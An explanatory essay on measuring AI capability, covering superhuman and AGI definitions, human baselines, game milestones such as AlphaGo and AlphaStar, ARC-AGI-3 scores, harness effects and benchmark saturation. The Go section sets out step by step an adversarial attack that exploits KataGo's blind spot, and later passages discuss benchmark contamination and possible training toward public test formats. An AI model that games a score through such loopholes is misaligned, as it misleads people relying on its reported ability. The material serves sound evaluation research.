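# How AI capability is measured: games, benchmarks, real-world tasks and machines that AI designs

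## What it means to call an AI system superhuman

The capability of an AI system is what it can do when it has a fair chance to do it. Researchers and companies look for evidence of capability in matches against champions, exam questions, samples of paid work, experiments comparing people who get AI help with people who don't, previously unsolved problems, long real-world jobs, and objects that engineers built from AI-produced designs. The public often hears the findings summarized as "superhuman". A superhuman system is better than a stated group of people at a stated task under stated conditions, and the word is vague if the group or the conditions are left out.

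AI has been compared with people since the field began. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the ambition to match human intelligence to the 1950s and cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. That definition suggests a simple test, in which a machine and a person do the same task and their results are compared. The outcome depends on which person is chosen.

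Writers differ widely on what counts as superhuman. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the usage common around benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. In this usage, a large language model (a system trained to predict text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) is superhuman once it passes the average human accuracy. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for systems that outperform every human. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is roughly a system that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher bar for artificial superintelligence: a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one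 problem with the technology of 2010. They specify the year because people do better with better tools, so the bar would otherwise rise as technology improved.

### Four things a claim has to name

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Anyone who calls a system superhuman also has to state the measure, because the same performance gives different numbers depending on what is counted.

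On a hypothetical 100-question exam in tax law, an AI system scores 82. Ordinary adults average 35, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. Practising tax advisers average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the best adviser scores 94. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the system beats more than 99.9% of ordinary adults and about 88% of advisers, but it scores 12 points below the best adviser. The system is therefore superhuman if the standard is the average adult or the average adviser, but not if the standard is the best adviser.

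The result also depends on the test conditions. If the system could search the web while the advisers had no books, giving the advisers the same search tool might raise their average to 80. The system would then beat only 58% of them, although it had not changed. The number of attempts matters too. A system that solves a hard question 30% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. That is much more valuable if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the right answer. Scores fall when a task requires every step to be right. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time gets ten steps in a row right only 35% of the time.

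Real comparisons have the same gaps. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Experts in the subject average about 70% on it, and the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88%. Those figures put the models above the average expert but do not show how many experts beat the models, or by how much.

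People who agree on every fact about a system can also disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or learning efficiency did not, and a definition based on economic value was inconclusive without data on jobs. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight.

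### Which people

Researchers have proposed comparing AI systems with at least four groups of people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks draw on abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "well-educated adult" and reports scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, both since superseded. Romero and colleagues would use everybody alive. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would include only literate, fluent English speakers.

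The group of people an AI system is compared with should depend on the decision at hand. If a firm is deciding who should prepare its tax returns, it doesn't help to know that a system beats people who have never seen a tax return.

Morris and colleagues based a scale of performance levels on their choice. The examples are narrow systems, which each do a single clearly scoped kind of task, and Morris and colleagues assigned their levels.

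| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (grammar checking) |
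| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

The system in the tax exam did better than 88% of advisers, which makes it Competent and just short of Expert. Morris and colleagues also rated general systems, which must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it, and in September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. That rating is now out of date, and Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

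Percentiles require a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same task, and baselines have often been poor. Romero and colleagues summarise a review by Wei and colleagues (2025), which found baselines that used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different test sets, or did not report uncertainty. A convenience sample is made up of people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers. If the test sets differ, a gap between the scores may only mean that one set was harder. Without a margin of error, readers cannot tell whether a lead is real or due to chance.

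A small sample is especially weak evidence that a system is better than everyone. If a system beats all 20 people in a random sample, up to 14% of the wider group could still be better than it, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the system would have to beat everyone in a sample of about 300. Burnell and colleagues say that beating the best score in a sample is a somewhat stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

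*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already found flaws in benchmarks for natural-language understanding that favoured systems over people or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence for or against claims that the language models of the day were superhuman. Two years later, the review by Wei and colleagues found that human baselines were still poor. The remedy is mostly better reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the system's.

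### A scale for the whole human population

Romero and colleagues propose to replace scattered baselines with a common ruler on which each step stands for a share of all people alive. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the logarithm. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer sits at level 0, a question that a tenth of humanity can answer sits at level 1, and a question that a thousandth can answer sits at level 3. A thousandth of humanity is still some eight million people. A system that copes with level-3 questions may therefore be far ahead of the typical person and behind a great many specialists.

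The scale starts from questions with existing human results, taken from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the ICAR reasoning tests, a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a set made for studying language models. A language model then uses a written rubric to rate how much each question draws on each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how people worldwide would do. The prompt describes the people who took the test and includes the question, its correct answer, the share who got it right, and the world population. It also includes instructions to allow for factors such as age, access to schooling, forgetting after school, and language. Romero and colleagues then work out a separate base for each ability by fitting a line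 through estimated difficulty against rubric level.

The bases differ a lot between abilities. B is about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a question involves), 5.1 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension, which means that questions rated higher on comprehension were hardly harder. The original scale used a base of 10 for everything, so a level-3 demand looked equally rare whatever the ability. With the new bases, a level-3 demand corresponds to about one person in 33,000 for volume and one in 130 for knowledge. Some of the fits are plainly unreliable. For social reasoning, the line slopes the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard examples.

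The method depends on whether a language model can estimate the whole world's success rate from a sample's. Romero and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale. They gave models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger test-takers or a single country, and asked for the success rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and correlated with the true rates at above 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. On TIMSS, which has more varied content and covers many countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points and the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' raw results correlated better with the full TIMSS sample, at about 0.83, than the models' estimates did.

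That test was easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample the model had to predict. Going from schoolchildren and volunteers to all of humanity is a much larger extrapolation, and no one has the true figures to check it against. Romero and colleagues take the ICAR result as a sign that better models will close the gap, and they may be right. For now, the scale seems sound in principle, but its numbers are provisional.

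### What a score measures

Even a perfect human baseline would show only how people do on the same questions, not whether those questions measure the ability that the test's makers say they measure. Psychologists call the degree to which a test does this its construct validity. According to Kearns, users care about whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because they want it to file taxes or price insurance.

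A score can fail to reflect the ability being tested for several reasons. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, lets a model score well from memory. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted results drastically, which should not happen if the test measures arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of memory for historical events measures searching instead if the system can search the internet. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that almost all had a weakness in how they defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers or drew their conclusions.

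Psychologists deal with noisy tests by pooling many of them and looking for the common factors behind the scores. This works on people, but Kearns reports that it goes wrong on language models, because the main factor it finds seems largely to be a stand-in for model size.

Chollet had made a broader version of that argument in 2019. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, and we can safely infer that they could have learned many other things. We cannot infer this about a chess program, because its makers can get strong play through shortcuts that have nothing to do with how people think.

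Chollet's extreme example of skill without generality is a lookup table. The table stores a huge number of situations with a good action for each, and matches any new situation to the nearest stored one. A video game can supply unlimited examples, so with enough of them the table could master any game, but it could handle almost nothing else. Chollet concludes that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data, and that neither necessarily makes the system better at unfamiliar problems. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Measuring it requires accounting for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones.

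In 2019 he thought that the neural networks of that time closely resembled lookup tables. He accepted that later methods might generalise better, but he wanted this shown by measuring generalisation directly rather than by citing a win.

Morris and colleagues instead hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. The two positions overlap. Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure when people want only the task done, and Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the abilities a general system must have. The disagreement matters when someone uses a score on one task to predict success on another. If the AI tax system passes the exam, a client with an ordinary return can be content, but the score does not show whether the system could learn to handle a tax code that parliament rewrote last week.

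### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. A system may be able to check its own arithmetic but seldom do so in ordinary use. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the system needs to know both.

For claims about capability, though, one success is stronger evidence than one failure. A real success shows that the system can do the task, at least with that set-up, whereas a failure may come from the system or from the test. Burnell and colleagues note that the quality of a prompt can greatly affect how informative a result is, and that repeated runs of the same task can end very differently, especially when the task has many steps. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test, which they liken to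 giving a person a calculator. Thirty failures in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 10%, but only for the prompt and harness used.

A system's absence from the workplace is even weaker evidence that it lacks capability. Morris and colleagues define their levels by potential rather than deployment because legal, social and ethical obstacles can keep a capable system out of use.

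A success is weak evidence of ability if the answer was in the training data or a person supplied the decisive step. Repeated failures are evidence that a system lacks an ability when several competent teams, with good tools and strong incentives, have all failed to get it to succeed. A single success also doesn't show how often the system would succeed again. That hardly matters for a newly proved theorem, since one valid proof is enough, but it is most of what people want to know about a driverless car.

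### Five questions for any demonstration

The same five questions apply to an exam score and to a motor on a test bench.

1. Who chose the task? A developer who tries fifty tasks and shows the best one has shown a strength, but not a typical result. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions and an independent auditor. Aguilera Briones adds that a party which profits from a verdict is not thereby wrong, though its independence suffers.

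2. What judges success? It may be an answer key, a panel of experts, a computer simulation or a physical measurement, and each makes its own kind of mistake. A design can pass in a simulator and break on the bench.

3. Who is the comparison? The answer should give the number of people, their skill, their tools and their time. If nobody took the same test, the result may be impressive, but it is not yet a comparison with people.

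4. How many attempts did the system get? One success in one try and one success in a thousand tries are different findings. It also matters who or what picked out the winner, and whether the developers published the failures.

5. What did people contribute? Chollet warns against confusing the intelligence of the researchers who write a chess program with the program that results. The same care applies to an object that an AI system "designed". If engineers set the specification, chose among the candidates and repaired the flaws before anything worked, part of the achievement is theirs.

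## Games: matches against champions, and games no one has seen before

Games were an obvious first test for AI because the rules are fixed, the score is exact, and people have ranked chess and Go players for generations, so strong human opponents are easy to identify. A match also makes clear who the AI is being compared with and what counts as success, which many later tests leave vague.

### Elo ratings

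Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. After each game the rating moves by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant, typically 10 for top players. A favourite by 400 points therefore gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat.

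The best chess programs are clearly stronger than the best human players. The top humans have ratings a little above 2,800, and the top programs have ratings above 3,600 on separate lists, so a program should score about 0.99 points per game against a champion. That figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings almost entirely by playing each other and the two scales may not be comparable.

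### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Many commentators took its victory as proof that machines had overtaken people at the game most closely associated with intellect.

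Six games are thin evidence that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. Its 58% score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 58 points, but on a rough calculation, two wins, one loss and three draws are compatible with anything from a 140-point deficit to a 310-point lead. IBM retired the machine without a rematch. The match proved that a computer could beat the champion, but the evidence that computers can beat every human player comes from the much stronger programs that followed.

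Go was harder for computers because it offers far more moves per turn and has no simple way to score a half-finished position. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned from expert games and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. The win came years earlier than many experts had expected, and observers took it as proof that a program could learn the judgement that players call intuition. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated very unlikely, and the program then played badly for several turns.

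DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. It started from the rules alone and used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match published in 2018, it won 155 games against the program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. That implies a lead of only about 52 Elo points, slightly less than Deep Blue's, but the large number of games narrows the plausible range to roughly 44 to 60. AlphaZero showed that a program could reach the top without learning from human games. However, it needed tens of millions of practice games, and DeepMind trained a separate copy for each board game, so its skill-acquisition efficiency was poor by human standards.

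### StarCraft and Dota: wins under restrictions

In the video games that came next, the results depended more on the playing conditions. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in matches published in January 2019. They played on a single map with only one of the game's three races, which was not the one TLO usually played. AlphaStar could also read every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. When DeepMind tried a version that had to use the camera, MaNa beat it. A later version used the camera, had a cap on its rate of actions and played all three races. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players on the public ladder, which is "Exceptional" on the scale of Morris and colleagues, below "Superhuman".

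OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2, 2–0 in April 2019. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and much of the strategy in Dota lies in how the characters combine. OpenAI then let the public play against the system, which won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games under similar limits. The system was very strong at this restricted version of Dota, but how well it would have played the full game is unknown.

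### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free Go program built on AlphaZero's methods, is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed and had the adversary play against it repeatedly. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it was learning to beat only this opponent, it never became good at Go in general.

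An early adversary won on a technicality. It got KataGo to end the game while stray enemy stones still sat in its territory, and the scoring rules used for computer Go count those stones against it. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained again. The next adversary found a real weakness, now called the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary builds a small, secure group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring.
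2. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary closes in and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Giving KataGo more time to search did not remove the flaw. Search is usually measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Wang and colleagues report that the attack could still win at up to ten million visits per move.

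A person can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied it and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. He also beat other top Go programs this way.

Elo ratings cannot represent this result because they give each player a single number. Weak amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo easily beats weak amateurs, so no set of ratings can match all three results. If we rated the adversary 2,000 points below KataGo based on its games against people, the Elo formula would predict that it scores one point against KataGo in every 100,000 games.

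KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, and another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. These win rates are lower than the original 97%, so the defence made the attack harder. But the new attacks were variations on the old ring, in shapes that a human player can easily handle. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different kind of neural network, and newly trained adversaries beat those too.

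So a program can beat the best human players and still have a weakness that people can exploit. A record against champions samples the strategies that good players normally use. It leaves out strategies that look pointless against a competent opponent, such as spending fifty moves on a ring that any club player would notice. A person who lost that way would watch for it in the next game, but a fixed copy of KataGo makes the same mistake again. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who don't know the trick. When a system will be used where others want it to fail, its results against opponents who know its weaknesses matter at least as much.

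### Pokémon and chess for general models

The programs described so far all trained on the games they played. Since 2025, developers have also used games to test general models, which companies build for writing, coding and other tasks.

Pokémon became the popular test. It takes many hours, and a player has to remember where they have been and what they were trying to do. In the talk *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt (2025), president of the non-profit ARC Prize, described a public run in which Anthropic's model Claude got stuck in one place for three days, needed people to step in, and hallucinated actions. Google's Gemini finished a Pokémon game that spring with the help of a purpose-built harness.

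Newer models do much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished the same game with a simple harness that gave it only screenshots. These runs show that models can now keep a long task going. They are weaker evidence about learning, because a model may already know things like which gym comes next. As Kamradt points out, models have seen a great deal of writing about Pokémon in training.

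In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena, where general models play each other. Eight models entered a chess knockout, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. The models received the position as text and could not consult a chess program, and some forfeited games by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. Specialised chess programs would beat all of the Arena's models. Kaggle has since added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing. The Arena's ratings only compare models with each other, so a top rating doesn't show that a model would beat a good human player.

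### ARC-AGI-3: games with hidden rules

Kamradt proposed a harder test, in which a system must win 100 games that neither it nor its developer has seen before. The developers of chess and Go programs, and of programs that mastered suites of old Atari games, knew the games and could build that knowledge in. Kamradt's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released its version of the test in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a set of turn-based games without instructions. The games use no language and assume only basic notions such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

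Each game has several levels, and the player sees a coloured grid and some controls. In Locksmith, an early example from Kamradt, the opening screen does not show the goal. The player has to move around, find out what is a wall and what can be picked up, guess the goal, and then plan a route to it.

The score depends on how many actions this takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at launch. For each level,

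score = (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1.

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and a model that needs 100 gets 1%, so trying everything until something works earns a low score. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

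The baseline at launch was demanding because it was the second-best result among ten people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people solved every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. In the newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto claims that humans reliably score above 90%, while OpenAI estimates 48% for the average tester. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is believable because, under the scoring formula, a person who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%.

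### From under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

At first, the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37% in March 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and Alberto gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Two weeks after that, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

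The early scores in that climb are not strictly comparable with the later ones. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and it did not re-test earlier models, according to its posts in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. A better prompt might have raised the March scores a little, but it seems very unlikely that it would have raised them to 30%.

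The gap between Astra's two scores comes from memory. A model plays by answering a long series of requests. Under the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense older material when the record gets long. The model's weights are the same in both cases. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the results down by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

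| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

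The harness mattered more than the effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter, which keeps the reasoning, used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and was about 3.7 times faster.

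TNW also admits that it spread a bad comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had shown in July that changing the harness to retain reasoning and condense history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the non-public games, and ARC Prize had deliberately made the public ones easier.

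François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, judges an adapter by whether it relies on knowledge of the test. In his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder quotes, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. An experiment from the launch shows why he objects to custom harnesses. With one that people had built by hand, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the first score was due to the people who built the harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, against the official 30.16%. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much its engineers knew about the games.

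Astra's adapter contained no such help. The 99.9% figure is therefore the better measure of what Astra can do when it has a fair chance, since no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because all of them face the same conditions.

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize defined that baseline as the median among people who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. That is easier to beat than the second-best of ten, although it leaves out everyone who gave up. Astra cost far more than the human players, who were paid about $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they finished. Its cheapest run cost $128 a game, even on the generous assumption that it covered all 135 games in the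 benchmark.

By November the best models had saturated the test, which Kamradt had guessed in his 2025 talk would last for years. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, so these scores should not be compared with 62.7%. Smaller models still fail. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third.

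### What a win can show

A win is stronger evidence of ability when the game is new, but once ARC-AGI-3 was public, developers could train models on similar puzzles without ever seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, the first Claude model developed after the format came out. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, yet scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. ARC Prize's analysis attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and similar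 tests on Astra and its successors would be more informative than another 99% on ARC-AGI-3.

Even on the generous reading, the games are small and simple. ARC Prize notes that their goals are closed-ended and their mechanics are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games also have no opponent looking for a weakness, as Pelrine did when he played against KataGo. Robots that race drones or play table tennis against people also have to cope with noise and physical limits.

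A single game also does not show whether a system gets better with practice. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests testing models on a series of games, perhaps of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering, because people get good at a game by playing it repeatedly. In May 2026 it described the evidence on whether AI can do the same as negative but "surprisingly patchy". Astra came out four months later, but its ARC-AGI-3 score does not settle the question, because each ARC-AGI-3 game ends once the player solves it.

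## Question sets with automatic marking

Most published claims about new AI models rest on benchmarks rather than games. A set of exam questions or programming problems can cover subjects that games don't, and a computer can mark thousands of answers overnight. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an early example from about five years ago, when OpenAI gave the same grade-school maths problems to a model and to children aged 9 to 12. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, which delighted the researchers. By 2023, OpenAI's top model passed the test easily. Models have kept catching up since then as benchmark makers write harder questions.

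### How a benchmark is made

The makers of a benchmark start by collecting tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned original problems for its maths benchmark FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task begins with a real report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the benchmark's makers also know how the project's programmers dealt with it.

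The makers then decide what counts as correct. Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, and the model submits a short program that returns its answer. The model earns one point if the two match and none otherwise. Nobody marks the proof, so a model can earn the point by guessing correctly.

SWE-bench can't work that way, because many different changes to the code may fix the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a computer runs two sets of tests on the changed code. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the repair broke nothing else. The model isn't shown the tests, and its code has to pass all of them.

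Finally, the makers may keep tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the rest. SWE-bench lacks this protection because its tasks and their solutions were on the public web from the start.

### Four hard benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Its tasks include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the tendons that a certain hummingbird bone supports (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*). The makers tested every question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly, so low scores at launch were inevitable.

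ARC-AGI-2 is the puzzle set that ARC Prize released before its ARC-AGI-3 games. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains the benchmark's hardest problems. It originally had 50 and now has 43. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

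| Benchmark | Best score near launch | Later high score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (o1, early 2025) | 56.8% without tools (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on the corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

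Anthropic reported both Mythos figures, and Google reported the Deep Think figure. Mythos scored 64.7% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. In January, Riemer and Peter had listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the leader, at 38.3%. On ARC-AGI-2, even Inkling 2 Small, which fails ARC-AGI-3, now comes close to the February record.

Progress is easiest to follow on FrontierMath Tier 4. In Epoch AI's autumn 2025 comparison, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and two months later GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. Epoch then found many errors in the questions and released a corrected set in June. On that set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest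 problems*. Part of the rise from 38% to 75% therefore came from correcting the questions, but these scores don't show how much.

Astra's 97.6% appears in OpenAI's table of results, which Vellum, a software company, reproduces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, and solving 40 of those 41 gives a score of 97.6%. Astra later solved the remaining one. By then AI systems had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

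Developers and testers have mostly stopped using these four benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its index. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists benchmarks from OpenAI's graphs for the November launch of GPT-6.2, and none of the four is among them.

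### Models that had seen the answers

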